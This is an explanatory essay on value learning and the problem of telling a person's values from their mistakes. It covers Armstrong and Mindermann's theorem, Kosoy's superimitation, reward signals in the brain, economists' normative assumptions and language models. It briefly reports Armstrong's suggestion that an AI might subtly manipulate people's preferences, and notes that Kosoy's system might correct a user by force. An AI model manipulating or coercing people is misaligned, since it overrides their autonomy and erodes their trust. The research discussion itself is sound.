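Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour. Two people who would do the same thing in every situation might still do it through different mental processes, and those processes could show what each wants. Someone who could read Ana's brain might find her liking for the view stored in one place and her mistaken estimate of the travel time in another.

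### One call, two reasons

Armstrong and Mindermann explore this idea in an appendix about a poker player called Alice (a different Alice from the one in the doughnut example). She is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob, where each player combines two private cards with five shared cards. The shared cards include two tens and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Only four tens would beat her, so Bob would need to hold the two missing tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold, which means giving up the hand.

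She calls, perhaps because she wants to win money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but under either explanation she acts rationally given what she believes about his cards.

Her program could tell the two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions, which in words are:

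- **Money.** Estimate the chance of winning from the cards. Call if it is above 50%, and otherwise fold.
- **Love.** Estimate the chance of winning from Bob's behaviour. Call if it is below 50%, and otherwise fold.

We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting what we saw would again require normative assumptions.

### Programs without labels

The two programs are easy to interpret only because their variables have names like "P_win". Without the names, we can tell only that the second program computes a number x from Bob's behaviour and calls if x is below 0.5. If x is Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose. But x could just as well be Bob's chance of winning, in which case she is trying to win and has mistaken his confidence for a bluff.

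We could look for the meaning of x by comparing it with the cards. Suppose x is usually low when Bob has a strong hand. Then either x is Alice's chance of winning, and she judges Bob's hand well and wants to lose, or x is Bob's chance of winning, and she judges his hand badly and wants to win. We still have to choose between a value and a mistake, now to interpret a variable in her program. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the old problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols inside a system get their meaning. The problem is worse for brains, where nobody has named the variables.

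Armstrong's 2020 post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, an observer can find out what the agent would do in any situation. *White-box* access adds the algorithm that produces the behaviour, and *structured white-box* access adds labels for the parts of the algorithm, such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Black-box access doesn't identify the algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. A perfect brain scan would provide white-box access, but a value learner also needs the labels, and more than one set of labels can fit the same algorithm.

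### Finding an agent in a universe of programs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a way to infer an agent's goals without labelling its parts. In an early version, called PreDCA (for "precursor detection, classification and assistance"), the AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, and for each one works out which programs the universe is running and which of those are agents. An agent is a *precursor* if it could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by something hostile. It then pursues a combination of the human precursors' goals.

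In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), the plan has become *physicalist superimitation*, which Kosoy has since renamed computational superimitation. The AI now looks for a single user, the only agent with which it has a close causal loop early in its history. For example, it might start up in a room with someone who can read everything it outputs and whom it can watch through a camera. The AI infers this person's utility function and pursues it better than the person could.

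The system learns only from the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no reason to change what they want. Like the rule that counts only earlier wants, this wouldn't stop the system from correcting the user by force.

Kosoy starts from a program instead of a record of behaviour for three reasons. A record doesn't show what the user would have done in other circumstances. It's also unclear where the user begins and ends, because their inputs and outputs could be light on the retina and muscle movements, or electrical activity at the edge of the brain. And an AI that learns from sensors attached to someone's muscles might come to serve the sensors instead of the person. A program determines what the user would do in every circumstance, and Kosoy hopes the theory will also settle where the user begins and ends. She suspects that some of a person's inner life would then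 count as behaviour, as if the person were running calculations on an internal computer and reading the results.

This gives the AI a much richer policy than an outside observer could record. But the AI still infers the utility function from the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies however rich the policy is. Kosoy therefore adds a measure of how much a policy behaves like an agent's to choose between utility functions.

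### A score that the degenerate accounts fail

In its simplest form, with the agent's beliefs already known, the measure is

g(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

U is a utility function, and K is again the length of the shortest program (Kolmogorov complexity). The minimum is over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π under U. The first term measures how complex a policy must be to match the agent's performance, and the second penalises contrived utility functions. The utility function with the highest score is the best candidate for what the agent wants.

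Suppose the shortest program for everything Ana would do is 1,000 bits long (a real one would be much longer). Suppose also that a sensible account of her values takes 200 bits, and that no program shorter than 900 bits could satisfy those values as well as she does. The table shows the scores for this account and for the degenerate ones, counting the length of very short programs as zero.

| Account of what Ana wants | Length of utility function | Shortest policy that does as well | Score |
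|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 200 | 900 | 700 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Sensible, negated | 200 | 0 | −200 |

The greedy account rewards Ana for doing exactly what she does, so only her own policy can score as well as she does. But describing that reward takes as many bits as describing the policy. Kosoy gives this argument. The negated account fails because Ana does so badly by its standards that a trivial program, such as one that does nothing, would do at least as well.

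So the score avoids the degenerate accounts and correctly distinguishes a reward function from its negative, which simplicity alone couldn't do. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann allowed any planner, including ones that work against their own goals, whereas Kosoy assumes that people want the things they are unusually good at achieving. That assumption is reasonable but normative, and no inspection of the program could confirm it.

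The measure could also lead the AI to treat a systematic mistake as a value. For the student who always misses deadlines, adding a taste for last-minute work might lengthen the utility function by 20 bits. If the student's performance then became 50 bits harder to match, the score would rise by 30, and the AI would conclude that the student likes the rush. Kosoy would probably expect a better version of the measure to avoid this. She attributes irrationality mostly to noise and to limits on computation and information, partly because people often change their behaviour once they learn that it is irrational. If the measure took those limits into account, the AI might attribute the delay to bad planning, but the measure would need a good model of the limits.

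### Where the proposal stands

Commenters on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised other problems. One noted that a very capable agent could get a low score. A program that searches every possible plan for the best one can be very short, since it needs little more than the utility function and an instruction to search, so subtracting the length of the utility function leaves almost nothing. Kosoy agreed, and said this was why she expected the current measure to be only a toy model. A realistic one would have to count computing time, and finding a suitable complexity measure for this is one of the main open problems in her research programme.

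Kosoy had also conjectured that if one policy is optimal for two utility functions, they must be nearly equivalent, meaning that around any given course of events they differ only in their units and starting point. A reader asked whether one could change the value of a strange position in the game of Go without affecting the best strategy. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, because one can change the value of anything that follows an action the agent never takes, and she suggested ways to repair it. This flaw matters for value learning because a powerful AI would have options that its user never had, and the user's policy might be little evidence of how good they are.

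Beliefs add to the ambiguity. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mind it a little, or think it unlikely and mind it a lot. Kosoy therefore suggests that an AI which knows neither the beliefs nor the utility function should try to recover only their product.

The score is also difficult to use for helping people, because Kosoy expects the inference to become precise only as the score approaches infinity, and a person with an infinite score would already act perfectly and need no help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy proposes giving the AI an advantage the user lacks, such as a faster computer, so that it could improve on someone who already makes nearly the best use of their own brain.

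The theory for working out which programs the universe runs also originally required that running more computations could never make things worse. This made the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, though most people can think of worse ones. Kosoy later described this requirement as by far the biggest problem with the framework, and has proposed a solution.

In 2023 superimitation was still an informal sketch, and Kosoy gave it lower priority than the theory of agents on which it depends. Her priorities haven't changed much since. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request by Kosoy, describes a team of two working mainly on how agents learn, reason about their own thinking and deal with each other, with superimitation as one possible eventual application. It was a request for money to fund a third researcher, and it raised none. Recent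 papers Kosoy has posted are about learning theory, including a new form of online prediction. She hopes eventually to build a superintelligent AI along these lines, once the theory is much further developed and researchers have tested its assumptions in small models. No current system could infer even a simple person's values this way.

### Reward signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have found something in brains that looks a good deal like reward. Wolfram Schultz recorded neurons in monkeys that release the chemical dopamine. The neurons fired when the monkeys unexpectedly got juice. After the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their activity dropped if the juice failed to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this matches the *prediction error* in reinforcement learning:

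R + γV(s′) − V(s)

R is the reward just received, V(s) is the long-run value the animal expected in its old state, and V(s′) is what it expects in its new one. The formula has the same form as potential shaping, with the animal's expectations in place of the arbitrary numbers Φ. So if dopamine followed the formula exactly, an observer could record the signal, treat it as a reward function, and have the correct one up to potential shaping. This would hold even if the animal's expectations were badly wrong, whereas behaviour alone can't pin down the reward function this closely when the planner is unknown.

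An observer who read an animal's dopamine signal would learn what drives the animal's learning, which may not be what it values. Addictive drugs can raise dopamine directly, so an AI that took the signal as a record of human values would conclude that people value these drugs highly. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Berridge calls these two processes "wanting" and "liking", and an AI that detected both would have to decide how much weight to give each.

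Even a simple artificial system can contain more than one candidate for its true goal. *Discovering Agents*, which sets out a method for finding agents in causal diagrams, uses the example of an "actor" that chooses actions on the advice of a "critic". The method treats the actor's goal as choosing actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal as giving ratings that match the actual reward.

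### Values in the questions people ask

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neuroscientists would miss some of a person's values even if they could measure exactly how rewarding the person finds each outcome and how good they expect each action to be.

Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha's conscious beliefs, feelings and choices now fit a secular life. But she still separates the Sabbath from the other days when she plans her week, and still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha values a secular life and also still values parts of her old one.

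Reinforcement learning researchers call what Masha has kept a *state space*, the set of situations and options into which an agent must divide the world before it can assign values. A decision about tomorrow could be a choice between working and relaxing, or between staying at home and going out. Two people with the same tastes may choose differently because they frame the decision differently. In Aronowitz's example, an experienced noughts and crosses player might consider the board and the overall score, while a novice also watches for her opponent to wince, so the two are in effect solving different problems.

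Aronowitz argues that a person's state space reflects more than their values, even if sensible people draw the distinctions that matter to them. She agrees that one could in principle derive a state space from explicit values and expectations, but argues that human ones don't arise that way. People also divide up possibilities according to places and buildings, how uncertain they are, and old errors and biases. Her argument depends on these limits of human thinking, so it doesn't apply to an ideal agent.

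This is a good reason not to treat stored rewards as a complete record of values, but it doesn't show which parts of a state space are values. Suppose Masha would give a cheeseburger nine points and roast chicken seven, but she never considers the cheeseburger because it mixes meat and dairy. An assistant that reads only her stored rewards will suggest the cheeseburger. If asking whether food mixes meat and dairy is just a leftover habit, the suggestion corrects a mistake worth two points. If Aronowitz is right, the suggestion may ignore something Masha still cares about. Her brain could contain the question and both scores without containing anything that settles whether the question is a leftover habit or reflects something she values.

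### What internal evidence can exclude

Looking inside the decision-maker can provide evidence against some of the degenerate decompositions if we assume, as the theorem does not, that a decomposition should match the parts of the real process. The indifferent decomposition requires that Alice's planner ignore what she wants, which is hard to maintain if changing a number in her head changes whether she calls. In the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions, the reward function simply lists what she will do. If she compares possible outcomes before acting, that is evidence against both, though they may still be fair descriptions of a reflex or a habit.

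The sensible decomposition and its negative are harder to tell apart, because they can have the same parts. As with the navigation program that chooses the lowest number, a brain's wiring wouldn't show whether its numbers are costs or rewards. Kosoy's score can distinguish the two decompositions, but only if we assume that people are good at getting what they want. Even once the sign is settled, several things inside a person could count as values, including what they seek, what they enjoy and the distinctions they draw when they plan. Somebody has to decide which of these an AI should serve when they conflict.

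## Which assumptions could separate values from mistakes, and who chooses them?

Armstrong's *Anchoring vs taste* compares two versions of a film scene, after which a viewer offers money for the bar of chocolate shown in it. In the first version, a character spins a wheel to decide how much to pay for the bar. The viewer later offers £1 if the wheel lands on £0.01 and £3 if it lands on £100. In the second, the scene shows whether the bar contains nuts, and the viewer offers £1 for a plain bar and £3 for a nutty one. Most people would call the effect of the wheel a bias (anchoring) and the effect of the nuts a taste, although the pattern of offers is the same.

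An observer needs a normative assumption to tell a person's values from their mistakes. Armstrong explains in *Normative assumptions*, a 2017 post about regret, that adding one works like changing the starting probabilities of rival accounts of the person's values. No later observation of the person can correct that change.

A useful assumption should at least exclude the *sign flip*, in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want and are reliably bad at getting it. People should also be able to agree on the assumption, or it should provide some way to proceed when they don't.

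### Charity towards strangers

Philosophers faced a version of this problem when they asked how to understand a stranger whose language nobody has translated. Suppose the stranger points at a rabbit and says a word. The word may mean "rabbit", or it may mean "cat" and the stranger is mistaken. In the 1970s Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must start by assuming that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. This is the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought it was necessary because an interpreter who believed most of the stranger's beliefs were false would have no reason to think the noises meant anything.

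David Lewis's version is closer to value learning. In 1974 Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from those facts what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed attributing to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had if we had lived his life, and requiring that they make sense of what he does.

In 1983 Lewis added that the second requirement alone is too weak, since Karl's beliefs and desires can be twisted together and still fit all his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a similar result about planners and rewards. To exclude the twisted versions, Lewis relied on a presumption that people want ordinary things. For example, we would presume that Karl simply wants a long life, rather than that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks.

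Charity excludes the sign flip, because a man who always defeats his own aims doesn't make sense to us. It also leads to the usual answer about the chocolate, since few of us would expect to like a bar more because a wheel stopped at £100.

The weakness of charitable interpretation is that its result depends on who is interpreting. Masha, the former believer, still separates meat from dairy when she plans lunch. One interpreter sees a leftover habit and another sees a value she still holds, and both may be interpreting her charitably. Davidson compared the choice between equally good interpretations to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which is harmless if everyone knows which scale is in use. The choice matters more for a value learner, because under one interpretation it would serve Masha meat and dairy together.

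### What economists count as a mistake

Economists have tried weaker assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out Sydney Afriat's classic theorem, which gives an exact test of whether any utility function could explain a record of prices and purchases. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear. Each week the shopper paid £5 for one basket when the other would have cost £4. These choices imply that the shopper prefers each basket to the other, so they fail the test.

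The theorem assumes that shoppers maximise something and that more of any good is always better. This excludes the sign flip and, as Krishnamurthy notes, a shopper who cares about nothing. But the test can only detect inconsistency, so somebody who buys the wrong cough medicine every winter passes.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that even economists who treat everyone as rational rely on assumptions that no choice could confirm. In their extreme example, a woman always picks cake over a painful death, but she might be happiest if somebody imposed the death on her without offering a choice. Economists can't rule this out from her choices, because she only ever compares the options she is offered, and asking whether she wants a choice gives her one. They have to rule it out by common sense. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that since economists already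 make such assumptions, they may as well look for good ones.

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) proposes that an economist first find bets that reveal what people believe, then compare those beliefs with the facts, and finally look for a theory of preferences and mistakes that explains behaviour in as many settings as possible.

For example, a woman has seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row and can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins her $1 with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins her $1 with probability 0.45. She bets on tails, which makes sense only if she thinks the chance of tails is above 55%. The likelier explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due". The alternative is that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, a kind of preference Kőszegi and Rabin call "wacky".

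Knowing her mistake helps us infer her tastes. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the reverse. Since she expects tails, she must prefer blueberries. An economist could also offer Ana bets on how long the river road takes. If she bet on 39 minutes, her choice of the ring road would no longer suggest that she cares little for the view.

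The method needs very little agreement about values, because almost everyone accepts that people prefer more money to less. This assumption also rules out the sign flip for choices about money, since a woman who wants money and takes $2 over $1 isn't working against her own goals. To rule it out for her choices about fruit and roads, we have to assume that she makes them in much the same way as her choices about money.

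The method works best for errors about facts. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier with no sweets in the house but never gets rid of them. She may wrongly expect to resist them, or she may hate the thought of admitting that she can't. We can't tell which from simple choices. They also cite an experiment in which heroin users named a price for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Users who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than users who were craving one, although the future situation was the same. This is good evidence that some of the users were misjudging. Kőszegi and Rabin think it was those who weren't craving, which is plausible, but the prices alone don't show it.

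In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid theories of what people really want. They separated the options from the circumstances of the choice, and counted one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when both are available. The viewer who offers £1 or £3 for the chocolate clearly prefers the bar to 50p and prefers £5 to the bar. For amounts between £1 and £3, the choice depends on the wheel, so they would leave the bar and those amounts unranked. They would also discard a choice if other evidence showed the person had misunderstood the options.

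This rule excludes the sign flip by treating choice as a guide to what is better, and it handles conflicting choices cautiously. But someone has to classify the wheel as a circumstance and the nuts as part of the bar. The rule also favours the ring road for Ana, because she always takes it, unless someone decides to discard her choices.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a "psychological shell", which they consider psychologically and philosophically problematic. If there is no such agent, removing the errors may not leave a set of preferences behind.

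In the chocolate example, the bar could be worth £1, £3 or something in between to the viewer without the wheel's influence. But the viewer always names a price in some setting, after seeing some numbers and not others, so there may be no price that the viewer would name free of all influence.

Still, people can correct their choices without having a hidden rational self. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and changed their choices to fit. This is better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion, because the standard comes from the person who made the choice. But a rule of consistency may not be enough to determine the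 correction. For example, it could require the viewer to offer the same price whatever the wheel does, without specifying the price.

### Regret, answers and emotions

Armstrong looked for assumptions in the way people judge themselves. An obvious candidate is regret, in the sense of the feeling rather than the formal measure of lost value. *Normative assumptions* describes someone who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, this person prefers the sword.

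This doesn't show that the person is rational. They might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that they tell the truth. Armstrong proposes letting the person try to get the sword. If they try to get it and then say they are pleased with it, the simplest explanation is that they are competent at both. They could still be good at getting swords and very bad at lying, but that explanation requires a more complicated planner, especially after several variations of the experiment. So a preference for simplicity can't exclude the sign flip on its own, but it becomes useful once we trust regret.

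Expressions of regret aren't always reliable. A person who unwraps an iPhone from a beloved but formal relative will probably claim to be delighted, whether or not they are. Armstrong concedes that a rule for when to believe people would be complicated, and that this removes much of the benefit of simplicity. He also warns that a system relying on regret alone might simply try to minimise regret. And people often feel no regret at all. The viewer who paid £3 for the chocolate because of the wheel probably doesn't know the wheel had any effect.

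A second post with the same title considers the broader option of trusting what people say about their values. People lie and misjudge themselves, and a database of known lies wouldn't solve this, because other people would have to label the lies. Armstrong therefore suggests first teaching a system to recognise the emotions and stories about themselves that people consider important. The system would then use these to interpret people's answers.

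Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of anchoring. In the first, people hear a random number in a calm classroom before naming a price. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them instead, and in the third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Even if the effect on prices is the same each time, Armstrong would call the first a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. We think people care about pride and reputation, but not about random numbers.

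This matches how most people would judge the three cases. Armstrong admits it is vague, and that different people and cultures would resolve the unclear cases very differently. A commenter added that even the standard demonstration of irrationality, a series of attractive trades that leaves someone poorer, assumes that the person doesn't enjoy the trading, since someone who loved being anchored would be paying for that enjoyment.

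*Anchoring vs taste* tries a more precise assumption, which requires looking inside the viewer's mind. One part of the mind models the situation and another sets a price. The film influences both, but the first part explicitly passes along only some details as relevant. Armstrong assumes that the other details are irrelevant to the person's values. A human viewer's first part passes along the nuts but not the number on the wheel, so the number is a bias. For an imaginary creature that did the opposite, the nuts would be the bias, and Armstrong accepts this conclusion. The assumption identifies which details matter but not whether they are good or bad. A viewer who offers more for nuts might hate them and be very bad at buying what they like.

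### Building a utility function from parts

In 2019 Armstrong combined these ideas in a research agenda for constructing one person's utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the assumptions.

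The basic unit is a *partial preference*, a comparison in someone's own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. People hold few of these in mind at once, so the system asks short hypothetical questions. It avoids long conversations because they could create new preferences instead of revealing existing ones. It then weights each preference by its strength, reduces the weight of those about extreme situations, extends groups of similar preferences to cover new cases, and adds them all together.

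People also have *meta-preferences*, preferences about their preferences, which adjust the weights. Suppose a man's wish to spend his bonus on himself has a weight of 5 and his wish to give it to his sister has a weight of 4. He also wishes he were more generous. If this raises the second weight by half, to 6, the utility function ranks giving the bonus to his sister higher. A viewer's wish to be free of bias would likewise reduce the wheel's influence on the price of chocolate. The system also corrects for factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, the system counts the wish for happiness and advises against the date.

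This method doesn't require people to share values, because each utility function comes from one person. A bigot's utility function would be bigoted, and Armstrong leaves combining different people's functions to others. But people do have to accept the method's treatment of these mental comparisons as a person's values, which Armstrong acknowledges is a normative assumption. The assumption excludes the sign flip only if the system can tell which of the two imagined situations the person rates more highly, so the system needs reliable labels for parts of the mind.

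The recipe's use of a utility function raises another difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no rate of exchange between them. If the man in the example can't compare loyalty to his sister with his own comfort, the weights of 6 and 5 are made up. Armstrong knows that human preferences aren't a utility function, but he wants to turn them into one because he expects a utility function to stay more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself.

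People may also reject the result. Armstrong expects many of us to say "no!" when a machine tells us what we really want. He suggests involving people in constructing the utility function and perhaps, if the result seems safe, having the AI subtly manipulate their preferences towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. This is a strong objection, because the only reason to defer to the utility function is that it reflects what the person already prefers.

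Armstrong estimated that the agenda had at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other methods. A later post, *Full toy model for preference learning*, applies the agenda's method to a simple agent with contradictory preferences. Working through the example led Armstrong to think there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

### Modelling people as they wish to be modelled

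Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, agrees with much of this but is less interested in constructing a utility function soon. *New year, new research agenda post* sketches a procedure for a system with unlimited computing power. The system generates a huge variety of models that predict the world and include a claim about what a person values. One model might treat "Charlie is dancing" as a basic fact and predict Steiner's day by assuming he likes dancing. The system scores the models using a few labels that people supply and rules such as favoring accurate, simple models.

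The system then uses the best models to infer how the person wants to be modelled, adjusts its rules to match, and repeats. If a smoker's behaviour fits a model in which they want cigarettes, but they would like others to regard this as an addiction, the system would shift towards models that treat it as one. A smoker who regarded cigarettes as one of life's pleasures would get a different model. Most viewers would probably want the wheel's effect on their offer treated as anchoring.

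In *Goodhart*, the last post in his series on value learning, Steiner concedes that this is self-referential, since the system needs a model of people to learn how they want it to model them. He considers this acceptable because he doesn't think there is a single set of true values for the system to miss. But the starting point therefore matters, and he lists which biases to build in at the start as one of the unsolved problems.

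The starting point matters a great deal because scores for accuracy and simplicity can't exclude a sign-flipped model. Such a model would also reverse the smoker's wish about how to be modelled, and later rounds could then reinforce the error. The labels have to exclude the flipped model. If somebody labels a scene of Steiner dancing as good, every model that values dancing scores higher and its opposite scores lower.

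Steiner wants the system to be cautious when reasonable models of a person disagree. In one of his examples, nine models of someone's tastes rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10 and the tenth rates it at 1,000. A system that averaged the ratings would get about 102 and recommend the meal, but Steiner takes the disagreement as a sign that the models no longer apply. His advice is sensible for choosing a meal but harder to follow for an AI that invents new technology, because, as a commenter pointed out, sometimes every option is unlike anything in the past.

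### Values that explain one another

Most of these proposals treat values as a list. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that values are structured, because people want many things for the sake of other things they want. This lets us be confident that a cousin of the French president, whom we have never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, since we can infer it from the cousin's wish to stay healthy.

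De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o for its own sake, and the impact is how much the person expects o to improve or worsen each other outcome x. In the paper's example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is −20 without the vaccine and −5 with it, so the vaccine is worth 15 points to her. A system that learned only that Miriam likes being vaccinated would miss her reason, so it couldn't infer that she would also welcome a pill that prevents flu.

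This structure doesn't exclude the sign flip. If we reverse every value, so that flu is worth 100 and the vaccine −15, the formula still holds. But the structure lets us infer more from each normative assumption. Once we assume that Miriam wants to avoid flu, the signs of the vaccine and the pill follow from her beliefs about what they do.

The structure also helps a little in judging whether anchoring reflects a value or a mistake. A taste for paying more after seeing a large number would serve none of a person's other desires and explain none of their other behavior. That is some reason to think it is a mistake, but some genuine pleasures are isolated too. De Font-Reaulx leaves a harder disagreement unresolved. If someone smokes only because they wrongly believe it is harmless, should an AI help them get cigarettes or act on what they would want if they knew the truth?

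### Are values found or defined?

Researchers often describe value learning as estimating a person's true reward function. Armstrong thinks this description is usually misleading. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. One is whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has a definite answer even if nobody ever finds out. The other is who really won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand. Everyone knows the relevant facts, but the answer depends on whether winning means the official result or a victory within the rules. Armstrong thinks the question of what a person values is more like the second.

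The distinction affects how researchers respond to a strange result. Those who believe in a true reward function will tend to see an estimation error and try to make the method more accurate, while those who see the method as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. Armstrong still held the second view in 2022, when he said on the AXRP episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* that there is no "true essence of human value" to reach. By then he was working on how to extend values to new situations. His favourite example was the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers successful even though the original authors didn't intend it.

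A commenter on *Normative assumptions* objected that Armstrong took for granted that there are no objective moral facts. Someone who believes in such facts could use the same assumptions as evidence about them. Armstrong answered that even if a true reward function exists, nobody has defined it well enough to check whether a method is approaching it.

That is a good reason to examine the method itself, but parts of the answer can still be discovered. The travel time on the river road is a fact, and so is what Ana would choose if she knew it. The rule that only her informed choice counts is a popular definition. Alice wants the café when she sets out and a doughnut when she reaches the shop door, and which of the two wishes counts is almost entirely a matter of definition.

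In all of these proposals, somebody other than the person makes the first decision. Kőszegi and Rabin keep that decision small by assuming little more than a preference for money. In Armstrong's proposal, designers choose a procedure that the person's meta-preferences can adjust. In Steiner's, they choose a starting point that the person can revise more thoroughly. It seems best for designers to fix only assumptions that almost nobody disputes, such as that people generally want to avoid pain and illness, and to let each person decide about cigarettes or kosher lunches. Even the undisputed assumptions would make a very long list, which is one reason to ask whether an AI could learn them from what people have written.

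## Do language models already contain the missing assumptions?

People seldom write down rules for telling values from mistakes, but they apply such rules constantly. Advice columnists tell readers who want an ex back that they really want company. Novels and internet arguments are full of claims about what somebody wanted and where they went wrong. Language models learn by predicting such text. A model that has to continue "Ana loves the river, but she took the ring road because she thought..." will predict better if it has learned that people act on false beliefs and often misjudge travel times. So it may learn much of the long list of undisputed assumptions without anyone having to write it.

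### Why this is compatible with the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who sees only a person's behaviour. Written accounts of motives add other people's judgements about that behaviour. Strictly speaking, though, writing is also behaviour, so any reward function can be paired with a planner that explains it. For example, a person's friends might always get her motives backwards. The designer therefore still needs a normative assumption, but it can be a modest one, such as that people's accounts of each other's motives are right more often than not.

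Suppose 100 acquaintances write about whether Ana enjoys the view from the river road, and 60 say that she does. An observer starts at even odds and assumes that each account has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each account in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each account against divides them by 1.5. Because there are 20 more accounts in favour than against, the final odds that she enjoys the view are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one. If the observer assumed that each account had only a 40% chance of being right, the same accounts would give the same odds that she doesn't. The accounts don't show which assumption is correct, but few people would choose 40%.

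The calculation also assumes that the accounts are independent. If Ana's acquaintances all share a mistaken idea about her, 100 accounts may provide little more evidence than one.

Some researchers already use language models to fill in assumptions. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and instructions. For example, someone might carry a mug around a laptop and tell the robot to keep away from electronics. The demonstration doesn't show whether the mug's height mattered. A language model judges which aspects of the scene are relevant, and training then discourages the reward function from depending on the others.

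*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to generate alternatives to what people did. If two people share one burrito at a food truck, what we infer about them depends on whether we think they could have bought two. Supplying these alternatives is useful because mistakes about the available options can badly distort inferred values.

### Is "human values" a natural concept?

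In *Alignment By Default*, alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the stronger claim that predictive power alone doesn't pick out human values. He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so their values must be in there somewhere, but it wouldn't show where, just as a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees without identifying them.

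Yet neural networks trained for prediction often represent trees simply, for example with a single neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. The presence of a tree makes a predictable difference to someone across the field, but the exact positions of the molecules in its bark don't. A system that can't track every molecule has to rely on such summaries. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that values are part of the summary of a human much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, developers might need only a few examples to point to it.

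One objection is that the things people value may be natural concepts even if "human values" isn't one. An alien studying Earth would have reasons to notice trees, rivers and friendships, but no obvious reason to weigh them against each other as we do. Wentworth has since narrowed his claim to the things people value, and says he is agnostic about values themselves. The narrower claim doesn't solve the original problem, because a system with perfect concepts of roads, minutes and views could still be unable to tell whether Ana misjudges the river road or dislikes its bends.

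A partial answer is that a language model has to learn what people mean by "what she really wanted", because people write such things all the time. Similarly, aliens would probably never think of the exact shape of a human body on their own, but would soon learn it if they met us. This answer seems right, but it makes the concept depend on human usage. Where people use the phrase inconsistently, a model may learn several concepts of values, and no fact about nature would determine which is right.

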